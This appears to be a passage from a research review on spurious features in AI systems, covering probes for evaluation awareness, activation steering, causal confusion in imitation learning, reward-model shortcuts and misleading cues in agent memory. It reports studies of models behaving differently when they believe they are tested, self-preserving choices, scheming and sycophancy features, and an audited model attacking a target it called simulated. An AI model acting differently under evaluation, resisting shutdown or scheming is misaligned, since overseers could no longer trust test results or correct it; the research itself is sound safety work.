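The standard probe's labels matched the format almost perfectly. Devbunova also had the ordinary requests rewritten in an academic tone without changing their structure. The probe labelled about 0% of them as tests, so it was responding to layout rather than formal language. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites accidentally included answers, which made them less like benchmark questions. The probe labelled only 55% to 70% of these rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed the answers.

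The labels record where a prompt came from, which may differ from what the model thinks it is. Someone who receives an ordinary request rewritten as a question with four options might well think it is a test. A probe that read the model's belief perfectly could then make the same 94.5% "error". Likewise, the opening line of a conversation contains little to identify it as part of a benchmark, so the model may have had no sign of a test to recognise. The experiment shows that the standard probe can't separate purpose from format, but it doesn't show what the model believed about either set of prompts.

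### Did paired training fix the probe?

Devbunova tested the paired probe on a fifth of the prompts, held out from training, but these came from the same four sets as the training prompts. Both sets of ordinary requests started as ShareGPT messages, and none of the tests did, so the probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's typical topics, or the style of a MuTual dialogue, without learning anything about tests. Prompt length may also have helped the probe, since Devbunova matched it only between the benchmark questions and the free-form requests, and the MuTual lines were shorter.

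The perfect score on MuTual makes this more likely. If the opening lines give the model little reason to suspect a test, a probe that flags all of them is probably detecting something other than awareness of a test.

Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe labelled any of them as a test. The model may not have recognised them as tests, since many resemble what a malicious user might type, but the study included no other test prompts from new sources.

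*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same two-by-two dataset to test whether models themselves could tell tests from ordinary use. The best of 32 model runs reached an AUROC of 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491, but it had scored 0.644 on chats where format and purpose were not separated. So the paired probe could sort these prompts almost perfectly when the model itself could not. The model's activations may contain knowledge that it doesn't use in its answers, or the probe may be detecting where the prompts came from.

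Leaving out whole sources would help decide between these explanations. A researcher could train the probe without MuTual and ShareGPT, then test it on prompts from those two sources. A probe that had learned to recognise only its training sources should do much worse.

### How the wording changes the direction

Even if the format is the same for both labels, researchers have to choose the words that tell a model it is in a test. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much this choice matters. Noël wrote six introductions that described an evaluation and six that described ordinary use, and placed each before the same task text. Pairing every evaluation introduction with every ordinary-use one gave 36 pairs, and Noël used the subtraction recipe to compute a direction from each pair.

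Noël compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two directions built from the same pair of introductions, but from separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. A researcher who checked the probe only on new tasks would therefore greatly overestimate how stable its direction is.

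The wording also affected whether larger models appeared more aware of tests. Noël scored each direction by how far its AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer, then correlated the scores with model size across four Qwen2.5 models. The 36 correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. With an introduction about monitored oversight, the correlation was +0.94 when the contrasting text described an agent partway through a job and −0.82 when it described a private chat.

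A correlation based on four models is weak evidence, since random scores would make any value between −1 and 1 about equally likely. Noël therefore split the scoring questions in half and recalculated the trend with model size for each pair of introductions. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, so the effect of the wording was repeatable. But both halves used the same four models, so the repeatable part may reflect how those particular models respond to each wording rather than their size. Noël also found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families, one with six sizes and one with four.

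Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Noël estimates that researchers would need about nine wordings to compare models reliably, assuming the models differ as much as published results suggest. Adding more test questions would hardly help, because different wordings rank the models differently.

#### Reanalysing published results

The published studies scored their probes on 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The "testing" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" examples are real user requests. Noël found that a classifier that only counted words, with no access to a language model, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use.

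Noël randomly swapped the labels within each contrasting pair from a 2026 study by Manek to see how well a meaningless direction would score. The resulting directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects awareness.

Manek reported that the signal's peak layer shifts with model size. When Noël resampled the questions, the peak typically moved across 26% of a model's layers, and in one case across 83%. The peak may shift with model size, but its location is too unstable to show this.

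Another published result held up better. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that awareness rises with model size, and its scores for 15 models had a correlation of 0.600 with size. Choosing the best of many layers raises every score by chance, but subtracting this increase lowered the correlation only to 0.561. Noël did not have the data to apply the label-swapping check to this study, so the trend has passed only the easier of the two checks.

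### Three claims about evaluation awareness

Researchers who report that a probe detects evaluation awareness may be making any of three claims:

- A probe can read a signal from the activations that separates test prompts from ordinary ones.
- The model represents the fact that it is in a test.
- That representation changes what the model does.

Signals that separate tests from real use are easy to find in a model's activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In all six models they tested, this direction separated benchmark prompts from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The two prompts in each pair had the same format, but the benchmark prompts and users' messages did not, so format could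 still have contributed to the score.

If a probe detects a model's representation of being in a test, its signal should persist when the prompt's format, source and wording change. It should also agree with other evidence that the model recognises the test. Heidari and colleagues had a language model rate how clearly each output showed awareness of a test, and compared these ratings with the probe's scores. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model and layer. In four of the six models, even the highest correlation was lower than random directions produced. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs were rated zero, so there was little variation for the probe to predict.

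*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a clearer target for its probes, which was to predict, before a model began to reason, whether it would produce a particular marker. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, but its results on two of them were consistent with chance. Directions built from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

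Changing the prompt can show that a cue affects behaviour, but not that the cue works by making the model believe it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response reduced average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. If belief in a test had caused the first reduction, we would expect the second introduction to increase compliance. Both introductions may instead have made the models more careful.

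Examining internal signals more closely doesn't settle the matter either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which an investigator examined the model's internal states and a judge rated the results. In 43% of transcripts, the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. This link is the judge's interpretation, and cheema argues that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

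### Steering a model's activations

To test whether the representation affects behaviour, researchers have to change the activations directly. In activation steering, they add a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes. As with a randomised instruction, differences between prompts then can't explain the result.

Heidari and colleagues changed each activation a to

a′ = a + α × m × v̂

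Here v̂ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, m is the average length of an activation, and α sets the strength and sign of the steering. They steered four models on 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK and compared the awareness ratings with those of the unsteered models.

Pushing towards the evaluation side increased the ratings in Olmo3-7B, Olmo3-32B and Qwen3-8B. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average rose by up to about 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Pushing the other way had smaller effects and did not consistently lower the ratings, but this was a weak control because the unsteered ratings were already close to zero.

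The experiment shows that steering with the direction can affect what models write about tests. But its source prompts mentioned an AI evaluator, so steering may have made evaluation a more likely topic without making the model believe it was in a test. The added vector was also large, as long as an average activation at full strength, and some combinations of strength and layer made Qwen3-32B return empty responses. The researchers left these out of the averages, which excluded the cases where steering had done the most damage.

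Any confounding in the probe also affects steering. In the simplified example, adding the standard direction (3, 1) would change the format signal three times as much as the test signal. Apparent benchmark format could then be the cause of any change in behaviour.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured an outcome less directly related to test awareness. Steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B towards awareness lowered its rate of self-preserving choices from 56.7% to 39.9%, while suppressing awareness barely changed the rate. We would expect this if awareness makes the model behave better but was rare in the unsteered runs. Words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of those runs, compared with 5.2% of the runs steered towards awareness. However, the suppression may also have failed to remove the awareness that was there.

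Steering a model by the same amount in a random direction shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Nayan and colleagues included this control, and report that steering several layers along the awareness direction changed results on three tasks while steering along random directions did not. That makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but the control doesn't test whether steering along a related concept would have had the same effect.

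*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) and with features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Both increased evaluation awareness by a similar amount. A researcher who had tested only the scheming features might have concluded that awareness of tests was a sign of scheming, even though a wish to please the researchers would fit the result equally well.

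## Why models rely on spurious features

A probe for evaluation awareness can detect prompt format instead, because format and purpose always vary together in its training prompts. Language models and agents can learn spurious features during training for the same reason.

### Two rules with the same loss

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Suppose that, in every training example, a cue matches the feature that should decide the output. A rule based on the cue then produces the same outputs as a rule based on the feature, so their losses are equal. More examples of the same kind don't help tell the two rules apart, and neither does testing on examples held out from the same source. In the grass-sand mazes, agent A could have learned to follow either the pill or the floor and received the same training score.

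The rule a model learns depends on its bias, meaning everything in its design, earlier training and training procedure that makes some rules easier to learn than others. Models often rely on whichever feature is easier to learn. When that feature is spurious, researchers call the result shortcut learning.

Researchers measured this preference in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They trained it to separate Spanish passages containing code from English passages without code, then tested it on English code and Spanish prose. It sorted the new passages by language. They repeated the experiment with 37 features, setting one against another in 1,326 contests, and found that a single number per feature, its strength s, predicted most of the results:

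log-odds of following feature A rather than B ≈ s_A − s_B

A difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. When the researchers left out one pair of features and used the other pairs to predict which feature would win, they were right 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes. Language was among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest, although harmful advice was stronger in a larger, 27-billion-parameter model. If a developer trains a lie detector on lies and truths from different sources, it may therefore detect the source of a statement instead of whether it is a lie.

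The strengths predict which feature a probe or fine-tuned model will rely on, but they don't explain why. How far a feature moves the model's average activations explains most of the result for probes, but much less for fine-tuned models. When the prompt named the weaker feature, fine-tuned models usually shifted towards it, whereas probes barely changed. The experiments used short passages written by another language model, so they don't show how strong these features would be in an agent's runs.

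### Imitation that copies an effect of the action

In imitation learning, a model learns to act by predicting what an expert did in recorded demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that the model can mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause. The paper's opening example is a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network given a view of the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives worse than a network that has to rely on the road because the dashboard is hidden.

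The light predicts braking well because earlier and later braking share a cause. A pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still there. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes ten times for ten frames each. The rule "brake if the driver was braking in the previous frame" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it, so it is right 98% of the time. But a car that follows this rule and isn't already braking will never brake. Watching for pedestrians would be a better rule even on the recording, but it could improve accuracy by at most two percentage points.

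De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in five control tasks, including three Atari games. They trained two policies on the same demonstrations but gave one of them the previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations, but the one given the previous action needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the other policy but played worse.

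They also cite results from an earlier study in which other researchers trained policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, some with a history of the car's own positions and some without.

| Policy | Prediction error on demonstrations | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

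The history lowered the prediction error but nearly halved the distance driven. The collision counts varied widely, so the difference in distance is the clearer evidence.

De Haan and colleagues propose finding out by experiment which inputs matter. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs, hiding a random selection at each training step. They then let it act with different subsets and keep the subset that earns the most reward. In two simple control tasks, this identified the correct inputs after tens of attempts. It also worked in the games, but only with rewards. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations helped in the simple tasks but not in the games. The method also needs inputs that correspond to separate features, and its results got worse when the researchers mixed the features together.

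Later work tried to remove some of these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the case where the misleading cue is the previous action. Because the cue is known in advance, the system can be trained entirely on recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead vary the state in which the system starts and use the results to decide which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert.

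*CADET* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits trained driving systems. It removes one detected object at a time, measures how much the planned route changes, and compares this with a physical estimate of whether the object could matter, based on its position, speed and type. The audited planner relied mostly on relevant objects, but in some frames an object that could not affect the car changed the route as much as a real hazard did. Hiding such objects removed the dependence but left the usual error score unchanged, so evaluators could not have detected the problem from that score. However, the audit never flags an object that could physically matter, even if the planner responds to it for the wrong reason.

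### Habits that create their own cues

In the brake-light example, the expert's behaviour produces the misleading association, but an agent that learns by trial and error can also produce one through its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

The main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal indicating which goal to reach. It earns +1 for reaching the correct goal and −1 for the wrong one, with a small penalty for each step. The agent can remember the signal, and at first it has to. Once it has learned the shortest routes, it always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. It can then tell from its location what the signal was, so it can forget the signal and still choose correctly.

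The location predicts the reward only because of the agent's routine. Under that routine, an agent standing at the green goal always receives +1. If someone placed it there regardless of the signal, it would receive +1 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 0. In the notation of interventions:

E[reward | location = green goal] = 1, but E[reward | do(location = green goal)] = 0

Suau and colleagues tested this by adding a patch of ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from runs by the current policy, did well on the ice early in training. They did worse on it as they settled into a fixed route, even though they still did well in the original maze. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored runs by earlier policies, continued to do well with and without the ice.

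Older runs help because the two cues don't always match in them. If 80% of the stored visits to the upper path come from the current routine and 20% from early random movement, the signal was green on 90% of those visits. A rule based on location alone is then wrong on the other 10%, so the agent does better by remembering the signal. When the researchers cut the store from 100,000 experiences to the latest 10,000, the DQN agents also began to fail on the ice. Random actions restored the missing variety. The small store was enough if the DQN agents kept acting at random 10% of the time, and the PPO agents also succeeded when random actions replaced 20% of their choices.

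Random actions don't always provide the right variety. In another maze, the agent picks up a key near the start and opens a door at the far end. It learns that being near the door means it has the key, and fails if it starts near the door without the key. Adding noise was not enough to fix this.

These mazes are all small, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings. They cite earlier reports of game-playing and simulated agents that relied on timers, their own posture or their previous actions. A follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (2025), emphasises the difference from imitation learning, where the learner does not help create the correlation.

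### Actions that a model treats as evidence

A model can also be misled by its own actions while it is running, without further training. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two closed boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings of the expert that leave out what the expert was told.

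As a predictor, the model works well. If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be in box 1. But when the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then applies the same reasoning to its own choice. It becomes certain that it has found the prize, although the true probability is still one half. The prize's location caused the expert's choice but not the model's, so the model should treat its choice as an intervention:

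P(prize in box 1 | choice = box 1) = 1, but P(prize in box 1 | do(choice = box 1)) = 1/2

The error persists even if the model sees the results of its actions. In a second example, one of five slot-machine arms pays out 75% of the time and the rest pay out 25% of the time. The expert pulls the best arm in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%. A model that starts with no information gives each arm a 20% chance of being the best. If it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, the probability that arm 3 is best should fall to about 8%. If the model also counts its own pull as evidence, the probability rises to 33%.

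This happens because an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best, while a loss is only a third as likely from the best arm as from another. Each losing pull of arm 3 therefore doubles the model's odds that arm 3, rather than any other given arm, is the best. In one of the paper's runs, a model that made this mistake pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. In two of the three runs of this kind, the model mostly chose a wrong arm. In all three runs where the model treated its pulls as interventions, it came to favour arm 1.

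Ortega and colleagues argue that language models can mistake their own outputs for evidence. A chatbot predicts its next words from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so it may treat a guess it made about the user's intentions as evidence that the guess was right. The effect should be small when the user's messages make the intention clear and larger when they are ambiguous.

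Self-delusion of this kind might help explain why Mythos 5 said increasingly often, as its attack went on, that its target was simulated. Simulated targets may be more common in texts that describe such an attack, so a model that treated its own attack as evidence would lean towards thinking its target was simulated. The investigation doesn't separate this explanation from motivated reasoning.

Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model acts and an expert then reveals what they would have done in the same situation. The model is rewarded for giving the expert's action a high probability, whatever the model did. The expert has to respond during training, because a recorded demonstration doesn't show what happens after the model opens a different box from the expert.

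### What a robust agent must have learned

Agents can learn causal relationships as well as spurious features. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs well under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. Their proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's decisions.

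Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp it can't see is on, and earns 1 point for a correct bet. With probability q, which the agent knows, someone presses the switch. Otherwise, someone turns the lamp off directly. If pressing the switch turns the lamp on with probability r, the lamp is on with probability q × r, and the best bet changes from "off" to "on" when q × r passes 0.5. If the agent changes its bet at q = 0.625, then r must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. We can therefore learn the effect of pressing the switch by watching only the agent's bets.

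The theorem also holds for an agent with some regret, meaning that it earns slightly less on average than the best possible policy. If the agent above has a regret of up to 0.1 points per bet, it could change its bet anywhere from q = 0.56 to q = 0.69, which puts r between about 0.73 and 0.89. In general, the error in the recovered model shrinks to zero as the regret does, except in rare environments where effects cancel out.

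The theorem also depends on these assumptions:

- **The agent copes with a very large set of changes.** These include setting or shifting any variable in the environment, even one the agent can't see, and any random mixture of such changes.
- **The changes matter.** Some of them must alter which decision is best.
- **The agent's decision doesn't affect the outcome through the environment.** Classifying an image meets this condition, but an agent that edits files or moves objects does not.

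Success on a narrow test doesn't meet the first assumption. Agent A's 99% success rate came from mazes in which the floor always matched the pill. Adding mazes with new shapes or colours would widen the test, but agent A could still pass it by following the floor. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to still learn some causal relations, though not the full model.

The third assumption excludes most of the agents that developers now evaluate. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title reports the same result for tasks in which the agent's decision does affect the environment. Even without this assumption, the requirement of wide robustness would limit what an evaluator can conclude from a benchmark score.

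The theorem also implies that no training method can reliably produce an agent this robust if the training data don't determine the causal structure. For instance, data on two variables that always occur together usually can't show which one causes the other.

An agent can get some of the missing information by acting during training. A car that brakes only when its brake light is on will soon crash, and the low reward will discourage that rule, whereas recordings of a good driver contain no such crash. But an agent can intervene only on what it controls. Agent A could not separate the floor from the pill in the matched mazes, however often it turned left or right. Suau and colleagues also found that an agent that settles into a routine stops producing the variety it would need to correct its habits.

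### Knowing a causal rule and using it

A language model may know a great deal about confounding from its training text and still fail to allow for it. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) tested the easier case, in which the prompt states the causes. It compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on problems in which two independent causes could each produce the same effect. If the effect has occurred, one cause should be less likely when the other was present than when it was absent. In the example of the two coins and the bell, the difference was 50 percentage points.

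The students' estimates fell by only about 10 points, while most models' estimates fell by much more. Most models also correctly treated the two causes as unrelated when they had no information about the effect, but the students often didn't. The problems gave no base rates, so they had no single right answer, but the models followed the stated causal structure more closely than the students did.

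The models were also less inclined to allow for causes that the problem didn't mention. Dettki and colleagues point out that this could be a weakness in real situations, where descriptions are rarely complete. A judge that reads an agent's run this way might overlook a hidden confounder. Irrelevant text in the prompt also made many models less consistent, though asking them to reason step by step often helped.

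Models do worse on causal questions when they have to notice the trap in the data themselves. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CausalPitfalls, a benchmark of 75 questions about simulated datasets that contain traps such as Simpson's paradox and selection bias. The easiest version of a question names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the ten models, scored 61% on the easiest questions and 18% on the hardest. When it could write and run code, it scored 57% on the easiest and 33% on the hardest.

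Some of this drop may come from the marking, because the easy questions list items the answer should include, such as adjusted rates and confidence intervals, and the hard ones don't. Another test by Du and colleagues avoids this problem. They gave three models data showing that a drink was either good or bad for health, and called the drink "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name in all four combinations, even when the data showed the opposite. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time, whatever its name, and so got both harmful cases wrong. These models are much weaker than those of late 2026.

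*CausalGame*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested 29 newer agents that could run their own experiments. Each agent designs a drone and decides how much to protect parts such as the engine and antenna. It can test up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, and sees damage only on the drones that survive. In one of the 14 games, a working antenna helps the enemy find the drone, so the best design leaves it unprotected and lets storms destroy it. Past records wrongly suggest that protecting the antenna improves survival. According to CausalGame's documentation, about 82% of drones with the best design survive, and an agent needs 75% to win.

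The agents consistently failed to work out the causes, and more thinking time didn't help. The small budget may account for some of the failures, since chance alone could produce a gap of about 14 points between two designs even if an agent spent all 200 drones comparing them. But unlike imitation learners, these agents could intervene. They chose the designs, so an agent that suspected the antenna could have tested it directly, yet they still followed the misleading pattern in the records.

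### Training data that breaks the tie

The most direct remedy is to add examples in which the cue and the cause differ. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one. If the preferred answers are usually longer, it may learn to reward length. Their method, CROME, adds two kinds of artificial pair:

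- **Edited pairs.** A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- **Neutral pairs.** The method attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie, because neither answers it.

A simplified reward model shows why the neutral pairs help. Let its score be w₁ × quality + w₂ × length. If every preferred answer is one unit better and one unit longer than its rival, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the loss, so the model could reward quality, length or both. A neutral pair matches the same two answers with an unrelated question, so both have zero quality but still differ in length. Training on the tie label pushes w₂ to zero, and the model can then fit the original preferences only by rewarding quality. Developers don't have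 to identify length as a possible problem beforehand, because the same argument applies to any feature that differs between the two answers.

The table gives the RewardBench accuracy of three versions of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B. Each version compares two answers at a time, and RewardBench tests whether it picks the better one. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

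| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| CROME | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

CROME had the highest average score for all three base models and both types of reward model that Srivastava and colleagues tested. Its gains came mainly from safety and reasoning. On the hard chat questions, CROME did worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons.

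A second benchmark, reWordBench, changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing which answer is better. With the same base model, CROME beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But CROME's accuracy was still 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower, so most of the sensitivity to wording remained.

One possible reason is that a neural network trained on neutral pairs could learn to ignore length only when neither answer fits the question, and still reward it when both do. Srivastava and colleagues also tried neutral pairs that keep the original question. They rewrote the worse answer to match the better one in content but kept its style. This version did best on reWordBench, which fits that explanation. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, perhaps because a rewrite rarely matches the content exactly, and labelling two answers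 of unequal quality as a tie teaches the model to ignore a real difference.

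## Spurious features in agent memory

An agent can also pick up a spurious habit without further training. Many agents keep a memory, a store of past experience outside the model, which they write to as they work and search when they face a new task. A misleading cue normally disappears when the run ends, but if the agent stores it in memory, it can mislead every later run that retrieves it.

### How memory keeps a cue alive

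*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes a medical agent whose memory links reassurance with good feedback. When a user reports having been shot, the agent reassures them and suggests deep breathing. The likely confounder is severity, since reassurance suits minor complaints and patients with minor complaints tend to be satisfied. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 such memory histories by hand for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025 chose the action that had earned good ratings before, even though it harmed the user or the business.

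A cue of this kind can persist through a loop:

1. The agent finishes a run and stores it, often because the run earned a high rating, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes.
2. For a new task, the memory system retrieves the records that most resemble it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that similarity shows what looks like the current problem but not what caused it.
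3. The model imitates what it has retrieved, including the cue.
4. The agent stores the new run, which now contains the cue as well.

The household agent shows how this can strengthen a useless habit. In its 200 runs, 76 fridge-first runs and 54 others succeeded. Suppose its memory keeps only successes, so 58% of its records start at the fridge. Suppose the agent therefore decides always to start there, and attempts 200 more tasks from the same mix. The first move has no effect, so 65% of the runs still succeed, which adds 130 records that all start at the fridge. Fridge-first runs now make up 79% of the memory, and after another 200 tasks they make up 86%.

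Keeping the failures as well would only partly help. The recorded success rate of fridge-first runs would fall from 84% to 71% after 200 new tasks and 69% after 400, approaching the true 65%. But the agent would still start every run at the fridge, so the recorded success rate of runs that start elsewhere would stay at 49%. The agents that Suau and colleagues trained in mazes had a similar problem.

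Experiments provide good evidence that agents copy errors from memory. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a stored task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They then had a driving agent retrieve the same examples with the stored outputs replaced by correct ones, and its performance improved immediately. When the agent stored all its own runs, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened over time, as expected if the agent stores its copied errors and later copies them again.

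Many agents also store general rules drawn from their runs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue that a wrong rule could return after it is deleted, because a run it shaped stays in memory and the agent later draws the same rule from that run. They compared agents that stored their rules with agents that wrote guidance for one task and then discarded it. The agents that discarded their guidance had a higher success rate in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points.

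This shows that storing rules did harm, but not that wrong rules led agents to write more wrong rules. To look for that, Wang and colleagues flagged any rule if the success rate was at least five points lower when agents retrieved it. In most of six settings, rules drawn from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an association. If agents tend to retrieve certain rules on hard tasks, those rules and the rules drawn from those runs will look harmful even if they are not. A direct test would plant a wrong rule in a random half of otherwise identical memories, delete it after some runs, and count how often agents in each half then wrote the rule themselves.

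Social bias may build up in a similar way. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with three kinds of memory on 3,776 decision scenarios. The models' bias grew over time and spread to unrelated subjects.

### A benchmark of planted cues

*The Trap of Trajectory* is the most detailed attempt to measure how far agents rely on spurious features in memory. Its benchmark uses ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and LoCoMo (a set of ten long conversations). The researchers collected 21,972 spurious pairs of variables from the records of these four sources. They attribute 7,372 pairs to an observed confounder, 7,064 to a hidden confounder and 7,536 to a collider.

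To find the pairs, they describe each step of a run by the user's query, the state of the memory, the agent's reasoning and its response. They add background variables such as task type, then build a causal graph with the PC algorithm. They look for pairs that are associated although no directed path leads from one to the other, and classify each pair by the following rule:

1. If the graph contains a common cause of both, the pair has an observed confounder.
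2. Otherwise, if no recorded mediating path connects them, the pair has a hidden confounder.
3. Otherwise, if the feature and a true cause of the outcome both affect a third variable, the pair comes from a collider.

The researchers then fill the agent's memory with records in which the feature and the outcome occur together, without changing the task itself. About 40% of the test questions come partway through a run and the rest at the end. One question is whether the agent should keep exploring in a spiral, given what it remembers, and a "yes" counts as relying on the spurious feature.

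They tested four memory systems with three models (Llama-4-Maverick, Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2). A-Mem and Mem0 represent each entry as a vector (a list of numbers) and retrieve the entries whose vectors best match the query. G-Memory and AriGraph also link entries in a graph and follow the links. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-27B on household tasks. The accuracy column is for the original tasks with clean memory, and the other columns show how often the agent relied on each kind of planted cue.

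| Memory | Accuracy | Observed confounder | Hidden confounder | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

The paper concludes that memory helps on clean tasks but makes agents rely more on spurious features. Its explanation is that a system good at retrieving relevant entries is equally good at retrieving misleading ones. The results in the table fit this explanation only loosely, since Mem0 was less accurate than A-Mem but relied more on all three kinds of cue.

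The increase from 7.3% to 61.8% is also partly a result of the design. The researchers planted the cues only in memory, so the agent without memory never saw them. A better control would put the same questions to an agent whose memory contained no planted records. *MemEvoBench* (2026) has a similar limitation. It found much less unsafe behaviour after removing an agent's memory, but that memory was built to represent the result of harmful drift.

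A reasonable prediction counts as an error on some of the questions. One asks whether a task will succeed given that the agent went to the fridge first, and "yes" is scored as the spurious answer. In the worked example, 84% of such runs succeed, so an agent that doesn't know the task type would be right to answer "yes". Questions about what the agent should do avoid this problem because their answers depend on what the agent's action would cause.

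The paper also says that hidden confounders cause the most errors in most results outside LoCoMo. However, the ranking of causes depends heavily on the model. Hidden confounders caused the most errors in all 12 combinations of memory system and environment with Llama-4, but in only seven with Mistral and five with Qwen. With Mistral on household tasks, they caused the fewest errors in all four memory systems.

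### Doubts about how the pairs were found

As printed, the classification rule seems never to reach the collider case. It considers only pairs with no directed path between them, so none of these pairs can have a mediating path, which is a directed path with at least one variable in the middle. Any pair without a recorded common cause therefore counts as having a hidden confounder, which leaves none for the collider test. The researchers must have found the 7,536 collider pairs some other way. The rule could find colliders if it checked for them before hidden confounders.

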